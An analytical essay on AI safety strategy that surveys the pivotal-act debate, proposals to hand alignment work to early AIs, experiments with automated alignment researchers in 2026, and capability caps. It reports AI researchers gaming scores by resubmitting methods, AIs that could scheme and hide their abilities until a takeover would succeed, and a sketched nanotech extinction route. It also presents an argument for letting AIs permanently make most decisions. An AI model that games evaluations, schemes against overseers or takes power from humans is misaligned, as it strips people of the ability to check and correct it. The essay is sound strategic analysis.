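Yudkowsky expects that once the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to within two years. GPUs, the chips used to train AI, are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. If a superintelligence cost $100 billion at first and the price halved every year, it would cost about $100 million after ten years, which thousands of organisations could afford. If the most powerful developers all hold back, everyone gains time, but weaker developers keep catching up. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky makes one exception, for a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software. The first premise therefore depends on politics as well as technology.

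To illustrate the second premise, he imagines an AI with internet access that emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order. It bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins, which form a tiny factory. The factory makes microscopic machines that spread through the air and kill everyone at the same moment. He presents this as the least a sufficiently powerful AI could do. Screening DNA orders might block this route, but the AI would presumably find others.

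Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that people would have very little chance of keeping control of the future if incredibly powerful unaligned AI were running on a server farm. But he thinks Yudkowsky's story describes what would happen if someone were magically handed such an AI today. He expects slightly weaker AIs to come first, and to have already either killed people in more ordinary ways or radically advanced human technology. He argues that these weaker AIs couldn't easily hide their abilities until they were ready to strike, because developers train AI to do impressive things and the training would select against any system that held back.

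If he is right, the first AI that tries to take over will face defenders who have AI nearly as good. That makes the second premise much less certain if the careful developers keep building stronger systems. It is less reassuring for anyone who hopes to stop at near-human AI, because if governments hold every public project at that level for twenty years while a secret project goes far beyond it, the defenders will face a large gap.

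### The pivotal act

A pivotal act is a single action that durably prevents anyone from building unaligned superintelligence. Yudkowsky's usual example is releasing microscopic machines that "burn all GPUs". He doesn't advocate this, but uses it as a mild overestimate of the power a developer would need to stop half a dozen competitors from destroying the world a few months later. He also tests alignment proposals by asking whether they would work on a system powerful enough to shut down all the world's GPUs. MIRI has since published an edited version of the list that mostly calls such an action a "pivotal use".

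A pivotal weak act would achieve the same result with an AI too weak to be dangerous. Yudkowsky calls such an AI "passively safe": it couldn't do serious harm even if it tried, like the AIs in Carlsmith's sweet spot. But Yudkowsky points out that a sponge is also passively safe, and owning one doesn't stop another company from destroying the world six months later.

He says nobody has named a pivotal weak act because none exists. If people could stop every dangerous project without AI, they could do it today. They can't, because others about as capable don't want to be stopped. An AI that lets them do it must therefore think of something they were nowhere near working out themselves, and an AI that strong is dangerous. People can't make it safe by checking its plan first, because if they understood the world well enough to foresee everything the plan would do, the AI would not be far ahead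 of them.

Christiano thinks this last step is probably wrong, because in almost every field of research it is much easier to check an idea than to come up with it. Formal proofs are an extreme case, since a computer can confirm a proof that no human could have found. The argument also has an earlier gap, since some jobs are beyond people today only because they would take too much labour. Formally verifying a large program is one of them, and near-human AI could do it without using any idea its users couldn't follow.

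However, extra labour doesn't remove the opposition that worries Yudkowsky. A company with perfectly secure software still can't stop a rival in another country from training a more powerful model. The labour helps only if it changes what the rival can or wants to do, for instance by making inspections good enough that both sides will sign a treaty. No single piece of such work looks pivotal, so whether early AI can do more than buy time depends largely on whether many pieces together could be.

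### Adding up modest contributions

Christiano calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He thinks aligned AIs can shorten the dangerous period without any single decisive effort, by advancing alignment research, demonstrating convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and using up "free energy". This is his term for the easy opportunities that an unaligned AI might exploit to grow explosively, such as poorly guarded computers or profitable work that nobody else is doing. If other AIs have already secured the computers and taken the work, a new unaligned AI will grow more slowly.

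Suppose the risk from unaligned superintelligence is 60 percent and the company's AIs make ten improvements. If each removes a fifth of the remaining risk, the final risk is about 6 percent, even though none of the ten is a pivotal act by itself. But this calculation assumes that the improvements work independently. If all ten depend on governments taking the danger seriously and the governments don't, the risk will still be near 60 percent.

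Christiano concedes that AI assistance doesn't make the alignment problem go away, and he asks why AIs should be expected to solve it if humans can't. But he claims that AI able to double the pace of AI research could also greatly accelerate alignment research. He and Yudkowsky therefore agree that somebody will probably have to align superintelligence, but they disagree about how much the first useful AIs can lower the risk before then. In the security work of 2026, AIs that were not trustworthy found thousands of real flaws, which gives Christiano some support. This evidence doesn't settle the matter, because people can test a reported flaw far more easily than an alignment method for superintelligence.

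*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* takes a position between the two. It replaces the pivotal act with an "AI defense system" and leaves the system's form open because nobody knows what will be realistic. The system might consist of many modest parts, as Christiano hopes, but somebody would still have to build an aligned AI capable enough to be used in it.

### Who should do it

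Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, objected to pivotal acts because of the harm that planning one would do. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he describes a company that intends to use its AI to shut down every other AI project by sabotage or threats. It has to hire people willing to attack other firms. When some of them leave, its competitors learn of the plan, fear for their property and even their safety, and race harder to build powerful AI first. Once the company has the power it wanted, its staff feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them.

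Christiano adds that if a company could restrict the world's computers by force, governments would see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly governments would respond.

Critch accepts that if the world lets other AI projects continue, one of them will probably cause human extinction. He denies that the leading company must therefore stop them itself. Well before its AI matches humans in everything, the company will probably have developed other surprising abilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who didn't believe them possible. Those outsiders can then help regulate everyone. Critch even thinks humanity should be able to disable computers quickly in an emergency, as long as AI companies aren't the ones planning to do it.

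A pivotal process is a series of actions by many people and institutions that together make the future safe. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch gives the example of an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices uses electromagnetic pulses to shut down any machines that seem to be running rogue AIs. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several countries and companies each designed, built or installed part of it. Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that there is no pivotal weak act, and sees this as a reason not to want any single organisation to attempt a pivotal act.

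Yudkowsky was not reassured by Critch's proposal. He asked who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He wrote that he had talked about burning GPUs because he wanted to be frank that such things are scary, and that he couldn't tell whether the proposal was less scary until it was less vague. Another commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* asked what an American system would do if it detected a rogue AI in China, and whether it would fire a missile into another country.

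These questions are reasonable, but Critch doesn't answer them, because he set aside whether the immune system would be enough to make the world safe. His essay shows that many institutions could share a task that Yudkowsky describes as one company's, but not that the task is possible with near-human AI.

A commenter replying to Critch points out that "safer" can mean two things. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, American regulators blocked many tests, which protected people from faulty tests but left them more exposed to the virus. A careful AI company that gives up any decisive action may likewise do less damage itself but make it more likely that somebody else destroys the world. The same commenter suggests a gentler pivotal act, using AI to copy the brains of the best human thinkers onto computers. Thousands of these fast-thinking copies could watch the world's AI projects and step in only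 where necessary. That sounds much better than burning GPUs, but it would require an AI strong enough to invent brain copying.

### Whether alignment carries over

The company's AIs behave well and it knows how it trained them, but Yudkowsky doubts that it can infer much about superintelligence from this. A developer can correct an AI's bad behaviour only in situations where the developer survives it, but the training also has to work in situations where bad behaviour would kill the developer.

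He expects abilities to carry over to new situations better than good motives do. If an AI has false beliefs about the world, its predictions fail and training corrects them. But if its goal matches its developers' wishes in every test and differs only elsewhere, training has nothing to correct. He compares this with human evolution, which favoured people who passed on their genes. Human intelligence carried over to problems our ancestors never faced, such as reaching the Moon, but humans also used it to invent contraception.

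Some problems may also be invisible until it is too late. An AI with aims of its own might behave well as long as it thinks an attempt to seize power would probably fail. A version that puts its chance of success at 5 percent would cooperate, but a later version that puts it at 95 percent would attack. Neither would have misbehaved before then, and the developers could easily have credited their training methods for the good behaviour. Yudkowsky thinks researchers can try to reproduce such situations in the laboratory, but he expects any fixes they find there to fail in a superintelligence that thinks very differently.

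Christiano accepts that nobody gets a second chance after a catastrophe. He objects that Yudkowsky often moves from this to the much stronger claim that people can't learn anything useful beforehand. Researchers can study deception in weaker AIs, for example, and if they learn to prevent it, they can then study the problems it might have hidden. He also sees no reason why developers would have to make a drastic leap from low intelligence to high, since they can keep training an AI as it gradually improves.

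Christiano suggests an analogy with animal breeding instead of evolution. He thinks that if somebody had bred humans to be friendly and willing to accept correction, they would quite likely stay that way in all the circumstances people face today. The breeding might eventually stop working, but if the cleverest of the friendly people kept supervising it carefully, that might not happen until their descendants were far more capable than people are now.

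This favours having each generation of AI train the next. If a successor is only slightly better than the AIs that examine it, none of them has to judge an AI far more capable than itself.

Small steps don't avoid the critical try, because some generation will still be the first that could seize power. The risks of the steps also add up. Suppose a single leap to superintelligence would fail half the time. Ten smaller steps, each with a 7 percent chance of failing, would be about as dangerous, so they improve the odds only if each is safer than that. They could easily be safer, because the developers would have learned more from a very similar system. But a mistake that one generation misses may also affect the judgement of the next, making it harder to catch later.

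The fourth premise is a good reason not to assume that success near the human level will continue, but it doesn't show that it won't. The sceptics would have a much stronger case if AI improved too fast for small steps, and MIRI does expect the near-human period to be short. According to *The Problem*, AI is unlikely to stay near the level of the best human scientists for long, partly because engineers can make an AI bigger more easily than evolution could widen the human birth canal. MIRI expects weak AIs to be better than humans at some things and worse at others, and strong ones to be well outside the human range.

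### Greenblatt's thought experiment

In the LessWrong discussion of *The Problem*, critics complained that it relies too much on AI going very quickly from human level to superintelligence. They also discussed whether three years of near-human AI would change MIRI's conclusion. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research then tried to separate the danger of the first expert-level AIs from the danger of what comes after them.

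He asked his opponent to suppose that a company had almost perfectly aligned AIs that outperformed top human experts in AI research, safety research, philosophy and most other work done on computers, but weren't much more capable than that required. They would try hard to do the right thing, even on open-ended tasks that are hard to check. The company would tell them to keep developing AI, spending 20 percent of its resources on making future models safe and 80 percent on making them more capable. Greenblatt thought the situation would probably be fine.

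Greenblatt's reason is the amount of work the AIs could do. He guesses that they might provide about 3 million years of labour per year, which is equivalent to 60,000 copies each working at fifty times human speed. Of these, 12,000 would work on safety. In two months, those 12,000 copies would do as much as 10,000 top experts could do in roughly eight to ten years. In six months, they would do as much as 12,000 experts could do in 25 years. The AIs would also improve, and Greenblatt thinks the company would probably stay safe at least until they were five times as productive. Two months at that level would add about forty years of work by the same number of experts. The AIs might also recommend a more cautious plan, such as spending more on safety or trying to gain lead time.

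Some danger would remain, because much stronger successors might start scheming if they appeared before the AIs had done enough safety work. Greenblatt says that anyone who still expects disaster must think that AI will improve extremely fast or that alignment is extremely difficult. He mentions one other possibility, that alignment research depends mainly on experiments and there isn't enough computing power to run them, so a huge number of fast-thinking AIs would spend most of their time waiting.

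The opponent replied that Greenblatt was assuming what he needed to prove. A method that works on today's models may not work on an AI researcher that acts independently, and a method that works on that researcher may not work on superintelligence. The AIs Greenblatt describes can do conceptual work that is hard to check, so perhaps they are already clever enough to defeat their overseers, and aligning them would raise many of the same problems as aligning superintelligence. The opponent also saw no reason to expect AI to help safety research as much as it helps capability research, and thought a pause was by far the most plausible way for safety to gain ground. By Greenblatt's own figures, the company would devote four times as much labour to making AI more capable as to making it safe.

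Greenblatt readily agreed that the company might never get AIs as well aligned as he had imagined. He put the chance that systems of this ability would scheme by default at about 40 percent. But he saw no strong argument that ordinary experiments and improvements couldn't deal with the problem at that level of ability. He suggested that the real disagreement was about an earlier step, whether anyone could align the first such AIs at all.

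The charge of circularity matters a great deal to anyone estimating humanity's chances, but less to the company in the example, which is assumed to have trustworthy AI. For that company, Greenblatt's scenario is a serious answer to the claim that early AI can only postpone the problem, because the AIs in it would use the time to reduce the danger from their successors. The scenario doesn't refute the sceptics' conclusion that somebody must align superintelligence, since Greenblatt gives that job to the AIs. His optimism also depends on the AIs doing good safety work even where humans can't easily judge it.

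### What governments could do

The third premise is most convincing when applied to an AI acting alone, or a company acting through one. A weak AI can't impose safety on governments and rival companies that are determined to resist it. But governments using weak AI might be able to impose safety themselves. They already have police, courts and armies, and can close a data centre without any new technology. Near-human AIs could help them draft a treaty, look for hidden data centres and check reports from thousands of legal ones, while people made the decisions and enforced them.

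A commenter on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* describes this as a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone who could build an all-powerful aligned AI in a basement wouldn't need political support, and someone who ruled the world wouldn't need advanced AI. Neither is plausible, so a realistic strategy needs some of both, and a group with more political support can manage with weaker and therefore safer AI. Yudkowsky's example of burning all GPUs illustrates how much technical ability a developer with almost no political support would need.

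Political support may be very hard to get. Another commenter objected that telling the United Nations to deal with AI doesn't help people who can't persuade it to care, and that "Humanity should do X" isn't a plan. Christiano agrees that governments often fail to cooperate even when the stakes are obvious. He still thinks the chance that they will restrict powerful computers is much higher than the chance Yudkowsky gives humanity of surviving.

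MIRI's own recommendation depends on governments having this power. MIRI expects human extinction unless governments halt superintelligence development, and its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent without an aggressive near-term policy response. They think people can avoid the catastrophe with such a response. Malo Bourgon, who leads MIRI, talked on the podcast Clearer Thinking about buying time with an international agreement that would track chips, limit the size of training runs and allow inspections. The halt would last until scientists broadly agreed that they could build superintelligence without destroying humanity.

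None of this requires an AI that thinks of things people can't. Governments could begin now, and waiting for AI help would require companies to keep building more capable systems. MIRI also expects the AIs most useful for alignment to be dangerous, and doubts that people could tell whether the AIs' alignment work was right. That is partly why its leaders would rather use the time to enhance human intelligence. AI inspectors might make a treaty easier to enforce, but MIRI's plan doesn't depend on them.

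MIRI is therefore asking for a postponement too, a long one that governments would impose and humans would use, lasting "for as long as necessary". If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, Yudkowsky's first premise would apply to the halt, and more and more people would be able to break it. Soares therefore argues in the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* for an international ban on research towards superintelligence, as well as a stop to large training runs.

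## Handing the alignment of superintelligence to the first trustworthy AIs

Even if the sceptics are right that somebody must align a superintelligence, people may not have to do it themselves. The third answer is to give the job to the company's AIs and their successors.

In an essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith compares two routes. Humans could work out how to align superintelligence on their own, or they could first build AI that does alignment research as well as top human experts and then continue with its help. He argues that building this weaker AI is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so anyone who could succeed by the first route could also succeed by the second. The second might also work where the first doesn't, because people might be able to build the weaker AI but need its help to align superintelligence. He accepts that both routes may fail,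 if humans can't build even the weaker AI or its help isn't enough.

People can use AIs as researchers while still checking the research and stepping in when they see a problem. Carlsmith says the handoff comes only when humans no longer contribute anything meaningful to the safety or quality of the work.

### What people would hand over

In February 2026, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny of Redwood Research described how a company might hand over this work through what they call full deference. People would rely on the AIs for everything and could no longer stop them if they turned out to be seeking power for themselves. The AIs would do nearly all the work of building and aligning their successors, make the strategic decisions, and manage risks from outside the project, such as reckless competitors, misuse or war. Greenblatt and Stastny think this would probably be the best strategy for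 a company in a great hurry that can't get more time, though they would much prefer to have the time.

Humans would keep the final say. The AIs would obey some group of humans, be honest with it, and let it change their instructions or shut them down. Humans would also settle long-run questions, such as how to govern the Earth.

That final say may not mean much in practice. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft from the AI Futures Project, separates handing off trust from handing off decisions. People hand off trust when they let AIs become able to seize power and rely on them not to. They hand off decisions when the AIs choose what happens, even if a human formally approves it. In the draft's analogy, a child king's word is law, but you would study his grand vizier to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour.

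An AI can be trustworthy and still be a poor choice to make the decisions. A charity's board might be sure that a candidate for chief executive would never lie to or defy it, but still turn her down because she would take risks the board wouldn't.

The AI Futures Project expects powerful people to trust AIs too early but wait too long to let them make decisions. For example, a company might let its AIs run their own data centres and improve themselves, but require a slow committee to approve everything they do in the outside world. The AIs could then take over if they wanted to, while people would get little help from them with other dangers.

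One critic found these terms unclear. The draft counts people as having handed off trust even when many AIs from different companies watch one another, because the AIs could all conspire. By that standard, the critic replied, shareholders have handed trust to the working class, which could take their property if all its members acted together. Two people could also agree on every safeguard while one said that nobody should ever hand off trust and the other said it was inevitable. The critic would rather ask how much oversight AIs have and how far power is concentrated in a single AI. Another commenter pointed out that a president who makes all his own decisions, but bases them on an AI's briefings, may have handed them off without noticing.

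These are good reasons not to treat a handoff as one event with a date. The distinction still matters to the company, because AIs that would never seize power might choose a disastrous safety strategy. Greenblatt wrote in the same discussion that his kind of deference means handing off almost all decisions, at least about safety within an AI company. He suspects that making AIs wise and faithful enough for this may be harder than keeping them from seeking power.

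He also thinks it could be right to give up control while there is a serious chance that the AIs are scheming, if every alternative is worse. Someone objected that people shouldn't treat this as reasonable just because companies will probably do it.

### Why not wait for cleverer AI

Redwood Research recommends handing safety research and strategy to AIs only slightly more capable than the minimum needed for that work, rather than waiting for AIs much cleverer than people. More capable AIs are more likely to scheme and better at hiding it, and people find it harder to judge their work. The company would also have a somewhat better chance of recovering from a mistake if the AI were weaker, though Redwood Research doesn't put much hope in that.

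Smarter AIs would work faster, but this may save little time. Suppose people need three months to make the handoff safe, and the AIs then have to do work that would take humans twenty months. AIs that are twenty times as fast as humans finish it in one month, so the whole process takes four months. AIs that are five hundred times as fast finish in about a day, but the whole process still takes about three months because of the human preparation. The weaker AIs can also study whether to build stronger ones, and can think about it for much longer than people could.

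Redwood Research worries that companies may keep making their AI more powerful while putting off preparing for a handoff, because handing over to today's AI sounds more frightening than training a better model. If a company's staff can no longer follow what its AIs are doing, the company will have made the handoff without deciding to.

The plan could fail if no AI is both capable enough to do the work and limited enough to be safe. Strategy and conceptual research offer few examples to learn from, so AIs might need to learn as efficiently as top human experts before they could do this work. Since AIs can study far more material than a person can in a lifetime, an AI that learned this efficiently might soon be far better than people at almost everything. Redwood Research guesses that AIs won't need to learn so efficiently, but it isn't confident and has no particular solution if they do.

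### The basin of good deference

The first AIs don't have to be perfect if they can make better successors. Redwood Research says that an AI is in the "basin of good deference" if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to make its successors more so. An AI outside the basin may make successors that are worse than it is.

Suppose the first AIs are wrong about 10 percent of important safety questions. If each generation is wrong half as often as the one before, the fifth is wrong about fewer than 1 percent. If each is instead wrong 50 percent more often, the fifth is wrong about half the time. To tell which case it is in, a company has to know how well the first AIs train and judge their successors, because the first AIs' own error rate is the same in both.

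Redwood Research says it is unclear how such a basin works, how easily AIs can get into it and whether it exists, but is fairly confident that something like it does. If there were no basin, people could still rely on AIs for other work but would need a different way to make superintelligence safe. Redwood Research thinks this is less likely than a basin that exists but is very hard to reach.

Redwood Research suggests aiming for AIs whose judgement matches that of top human experts in safety research. Some people object that these experts disagree about almost everything, so good judgement must be too hard to achieve. Redwood replies that poor judgement within the range of thoughtful experts would mostly waste effort, perhaps making progress five times slower. It would accept AIs that reasoned as well as either Daniel Kokotajlo or Nate Soares, although the two disagree a great deal. Plans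 that rely on human researchers face the same disagreements.

The AIs would also have to stay reliable through the equivalent of decades of work, mostly without human help. Thousands of copies that talk mainly to one another might develop a shared delusion. Redwood Research guesses that building AIs that safely match experts for a month will be harder than extending that to ten years, partly because the AIs can help with the later stages.

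#### Mistakes that nobody notices

Honest AIs could ruin this process by making mistakes, a risk that Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Each generation of AIs helps people estimate how likely the next one is to be scheming. If the estimate is wrongly reassuring, the company puts a dangerous AI to work, and that AI then helps to assess its own successor.

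An AI doing alignment research may make mistakes that are unusually hard to find. Suppose it makes a hundred kinds of mistake and its human reviewers notice ninety. Training it to satisfy them may remove those ninety, leaving only the ten they can't see. AIs also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI that designs a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested.

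Combining the evidence is also difficult. If five independent tests would each miss a scheming AI one time in five, all five would miss it about once in 3,000 times. But if the tests all rest on the same false assumption, they could all miss it one time in five. Copies of a single AI are especially likely to share assumptions because they have the same training.

Researchers in other sciences correct such mistakes by testing ideas again. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Alignment researchers may not get to test again after what Yudkowsky calls the first critical try.

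Carlsmith is more hopeful about part of the work, because he thinks much alignment research is ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of judging. Conceptual research is harder to judge because people can often do little more than think about whether an argument is right. He would automate the experimental work first and use it to find better ways of judging the rest. For example, AIs could run thousands of experiments on whether models trained to be honest about checkable questions are also honest about uncheckable ones.

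This order is reasonable, but people would still have to decide whether results from today's models will hold for their successors. Bowkis and colleagues include this kind of decision among those that people get wrong without noticing. They see some hope for automation, but think researchers first need reliable ways to train AIs for work that human judges can't assess well.

### Whether there is enough time

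The AIs would also have to keep ahead of outside dangers. Making each more capable generation safe takes extra work beyond making it capable, which Redwood Research calls the "deference-goodness tax". This extra work might be negligible if somebody had already found a safety method that worked at every level of capability, or it might take ten times as much effort as the capability research. Redwood Research expects it to become small eventually because the AIs will supply more and more thinking. It thinks this will help safety research more than capability research, which depends more on computing power.

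The AIs can also buy time as they go. They might help negotiate a slowdown, persuade governments to act, give competitors better safety methods or sabotage a rival's project. Redwood Research gives no formula, but its argument amounts to a condition that has to hold at every step n:

L₀ + Σ_{j<n} b_j ≥ Σ_{j≤n} τ_j

Here L₀ is the lead in months at the handoff, τ_j is the months of safety work that step j requires, and b_j is the months that AIs at step j can buy once they are safe to use. The initial lead plus the time bought so far must cover all the safety work needed so far. Suppose the initial lead is three months. The first three steps require two, three and four months of safety work, and AIs at the first two steps can buy three and two months.

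| Step | Lead plus time bought so far | Safety work needed so far | Months to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | −1 |

The AIs at the third step might be able to buy ten years, but the step fails because they won't be safe to use until a month after the rival arrives. One more month at the start would have been enough to prevent this. The AIs could also skip some safety work and accept more risk, which might be reasonable if the rival is reckless enough.

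Time bought early is therefore worth more than the same amount bought late. Redwood Research would have the company spend most of its six-month lead before the handoff, making the first AIs as good as possible, and leave the rest for the AIs to use. Nobody knows in advance how much time the AIs will need, so the company could leave them too little.

Redwood Research tentatively estimates that after a good start, the AIs would have a better than 90 percent chance of managing the risks with only a small or moderate lead, such as one month.

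The estimate assumes a good start, meaning that the first AIs are trustworthy even on work that people can't check. It also assumes that the company lets them slow down. Redwood Research says the company's leaders might dismiss the AIs' warnings as excessive caution, or order them to go as fast as possible.

Greenblatt also helped write the AI 2040 roadmap, which warns that a takeover is arguably the most likely outcome. This doesn't contradict the 90 percent estimate, which assumes a good start, because the roadmap's warning also covers the risk of never getting one. If the company had a 40 percent chance of a good start and no hope otherwise, its overall chance of success would be about 36 percent.

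### The case for an early handoff

One sympathetic reader of Greenblatt has reconstructed the conditions under which a quick handoff would be best. In this scenario, a rival is three months from an intelligence explosion, and the careful company needs 25 to 125 years of conceptual progress to deal with it safely, so the AIs would have to work 100 to 500 times as fast as today's human researchers.

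They might manage this by thinking fifty times as fast as people, and having 100,000 copies at work instead of a thousand humans could speed things up another ten or twenty times. But the reader guesses that if people had to understand and check everything, the work would go only about ten times as fast as it would with humans alone. On these figures, three months would yield two and a half years of progress, which would not be enough to deal with the rival.

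Without those checks, the plan depends entirely on the AIs not scheming, which is a reason to use weaker ones. The company can also train weaker AIs sooner, which leaves more time to test them and for them to work. If it waits too long, it may need a more capable AI to finish in time. Training that AI takes up more of the company's lead, so it may then need an even more capable one.

The argument depends heavily on how much conceptual work there is. If there were only five years of it, the company in the example could finish in its six months by working at ten times the usual speed, with people checking everything. No one has measured the amount, and the reader's range is a guess.

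The reader also lists several weaknesses. The leading company may not be willing to slow down at all, or it may keep training until a fixed date regardless of what its AIs can do. Larger models might be less likely to scheme, for instance if they can learn from fewer and better examples. The argument leaves out the danger that the company's leaders or its government use the AIs to seize power. It also treats a catastrophe after one month as no worse than one after six, although governments might act or the rival might fail in the extra five months. The reader is skeptical of chaining together so many uncertain assumptions, and thinks it may be better to follow simple rules, such as not doing things one expects to cause a catastrophe.

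*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes other choices for a company if a handoff looks too dangerous. The company could let its competitors overtake it while it puts all its resources into safety research that they can use. Or it could use AI to help copy human brains onto computers, so that people could think at AI speeds. The roadmap's estimate, made with very low confidence, is that this would take an enormous effort and three to five years, far more time than the company has.

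### What AI researchers could do in 2026

Two experiments published in August 2026 tested whether AIs could do this kind of research. Both mainly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but for very different work.

#### Reducing failures that tests can measure

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that existing tests can measure, such as deception, helping with harmful requests and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. For each, five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier papers, proposed ways to train a small model, tried them and shared the results.

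Their score was the fraction of the possible improvement that they achieved. If training raised a model's rate of honest answers from 60 to 80 percent, their score on that test was one half. Failing to improve on any one of the several tests brought the combined score to zero. They also weren't allowed to copy a stronger model's behaviour or greatly damage the small model's other abilities.

The AIs reduced all ten failures. The best methods also helped on a test the AIs had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the failures, 28 human safety researchers had each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea for all seven, after about six hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150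 attempts.

A smaller trial comes closer to the third answer, because a weaker AI helped to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it raised that version's score on an alignment test to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model, which had Anthropic's full training. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 could try more than fifty solutions on the same sort of test used to score the final result. The trial also didn't show whether the improvement would last through extensive further training.

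The AI researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same method, hoping for a luckier score. The paper doesn't report any method from these attempts as a success. But the AIs weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so this doesn't show that people would catch an AI that was.

#### Answering an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished research papers. One was about controlling the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data no longer resembles a model's training data. The AI had six days for each, $3,000 to spend on its own thinking and a separate budget for computing. The researchers who wrote the papers then judged its work as if it were a submission to a leading conference.

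They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The AI had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and its first ideas resembled the authors' own. But it gave up on the ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. In one project, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. It used less than half of its thinking budget in both projects.

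AI reviewers had pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found. The AI doing the research mostly responded by adding caveats and claiming less, instead of looking for a better approach. This suggests that AIs may recognise weak research before they can produce strong research. However, the most critical reviewers never saw a good paper, so they may have been inclined to reject anything.

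When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same problems appeared. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the judges knew an AI had written the work and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models.

Together, the experiments fit Carlsmith's view that AIs will master experimental alignment research before conceptual research. Opus 4.8 did very well when people chose the goal and a computer kept score, but badly when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer and when to start again. An AI in charge of safety would have to make such decisions constantly. If it abandoned a promising alignment method after one weak test, or stopped looking for dangers with half its time left, honest reporting wouldn't make up for the loss.

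The company could already give AIs like these a lot of useful safety work, but the results give it no reason to let them decide whether a successor is safe. Newer models may do better, but no score on the first kind of experiment can show that they are ready for a handoff.

### Handing over for good

Redwood Research wants AIs to manage a crisis and humans to stay in charge of what comes afterwards. Others would let AIs make the most important decisions permanently. Bentham's Bulldog argues for this in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), a personal guest post written while the blogger was a visiting scholar at Forethought.

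The post argues that AIs could become more virtuous than people, as well as cleverer and faster. It also argues for AIs that think carefully about ethics and sometimes change their values as a result, because AIs that just preserved today's human values might preserve terrible mistakes. For example, philosophers disagree about whether it is good to create huge numbers of people whose lives are only slightly worth living. A civilization that spread through space with the wrong answer could waste most of what it might have achieved.

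Bentham's Bulldog would wait until there was strong evidence that AIs weren't scheming. He would also want them to be better at philosophy than the best humans, to have stable preferences that change only for good reasons, and to be unwilling to lock in their present values. They should also have a record of good decisions on smaller matters, such as running a company. He accepts that today's AIs don't have consistent enough preferences.

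One objection is that humans would lose control of their future. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people already hand power to elected representatives, and that keeping power in human hands might deny a voice to vast numbers of conscious AIs. The post suggests giving AIs political rights, so that they gradually come to make most decisions as their numbers grow. Humans could keep control of nearby resources while AIs decided how to use more distant parts of space.

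Humans might not be able to remove these AIs the way voters can remove their representatives. If 8 billion people shared elections with 80 billion AIs, for example, people would cast about 9 percent of the votes. Humans could then correct a mistake only if the AIs were willing to change their minds. If the AIs' idea of a good argument were subtly wrong, more reflection could lead them further astray.

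People would also have to decide beforehand whether the AIs were good enough at ethics. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans. But the philosophers would be judging reasoning that is supposed to be better than their own, on questions that no experiment can settle.

Redwood Research considers it substantially riskier to build AIs that directly pursue what is good than to build AIs that remain under human authority. Its plan leaves the permanent decision open, at least in principle, so people can make it later with better advice instead of having to settle it within a six-month lead.

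## Holding AI below superintelligence

If every developer stopped at the level the company has reached, nobody would have to align a superintelligence yet. The world would have AI about as capable as top human experts, and governments would forbid anything more capable.

A capability cap is a limit on how powerful an AI anyone may build. It might last only until people knew how to build more powerful AI safely, or it might be permanent. A permanent cap would have to pass the five tests for an end state. The first test, stopping new builders, gets harder to pass as chips and AI methods improve.

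### What a cap needs

Inspectors need a limit they can measure. Capability is hard to define in a treaty, because an AI may be brilliant at biology and poor at planning. It is also hard to measure, because a scheming AI could fail tests on purpose to stay under the limit. Governments might instead limit the number of calculations used to train an AI, which inspectors can count, or they might limit particular activities. For example, IFP proposes thresholds for automated AI research, with incentives for companies that cross one to move resources to other work, such as running AI for customers. Trustworthy AI would make a limit on capability more practical, because it would do its best in every test and point out abilities the test missed.

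Governments also have to control the chips. In *Introducing Plan A*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander explains that only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, can design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. Governments could order those factories to supply only licensed customers. Chips already sold are harder to find, but most are in huge data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces. AIs could help find the rest by comparing millions of sales records, shipping documents and electricity bills.

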